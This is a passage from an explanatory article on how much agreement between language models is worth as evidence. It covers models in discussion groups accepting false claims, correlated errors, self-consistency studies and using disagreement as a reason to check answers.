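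The other four models did not accept the false claims. One of them, Qwen2.5 3B, is smaller than Qwen2.5 7B, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Dhayalkar also ran simulations with 10,000 agents, but these used a formula fitted to the models' measured responses instead of the models themselves. The groups of actual models discussed only two false claims, and much larger models may behave differently.

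Discussion also makes the final agreement less informative, because each participant has heard what the others think. If 12 copies of a model begin with different answers and all end with the same one, their agreement is not 12 separate pieces of evidence. A user who wants to count votes should collect them before the discussion starts. Even those votes are not fully independent, because copies of one model start with the same beliefs.

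### What agreement is worth

Agreement between models supports a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to accept it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and two models would both accept it 84% of the time if it were. The table uses the earlier false-agreement rates of 2% and 5.6% and adds an invented rate of 60% for popular myths.

| If the claim is false | Both models accept it | Chance that it is true, given that both accept it |
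|---|---|---|
| The models' errors are independent | 2% | 98% |
| Their error correlation is 0.3 | 5.6% | 94% |
| It is a popular myth | 60% | 58% |

An average false-agreement rate can therefore mislead. Two models might rarely agree on falsehoods overall but agree on most of the popular myths, and their agreement would falsely reassure a user who asks about one.

The value of agreement also differs between models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured agreement among repeated answers from the same model. Across several models and tests, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test, 20% of the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated that often were wrong. There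 is therefore no single level of agreement above which an answer is safe.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. When a program stopped as soon as the answers agreed, it used 60% fewer samples and made no more errors than when it collected all 50.

Agreement on a specific answer to an open question is stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no, because it is less likely to happen by chance. Two models guessing a stranger's birthday at random would match only about once in 365 attempts. But models that give the same date might both have learned the same wrong one from one website. Similarly, the appearance of the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in two companies' models shows only that they learned from related texts.

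When two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, however similar their training. Disagreement is therefore a reliable reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which model, if either, is right. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper on polling models, recommends using agreement to help decide which questions need evidence, tools or a human check. Because models can agree on a falsehood, a user with a lot at stake should also check some answers on which the models agree, starting with subjects where the training text is likely to be wrong.
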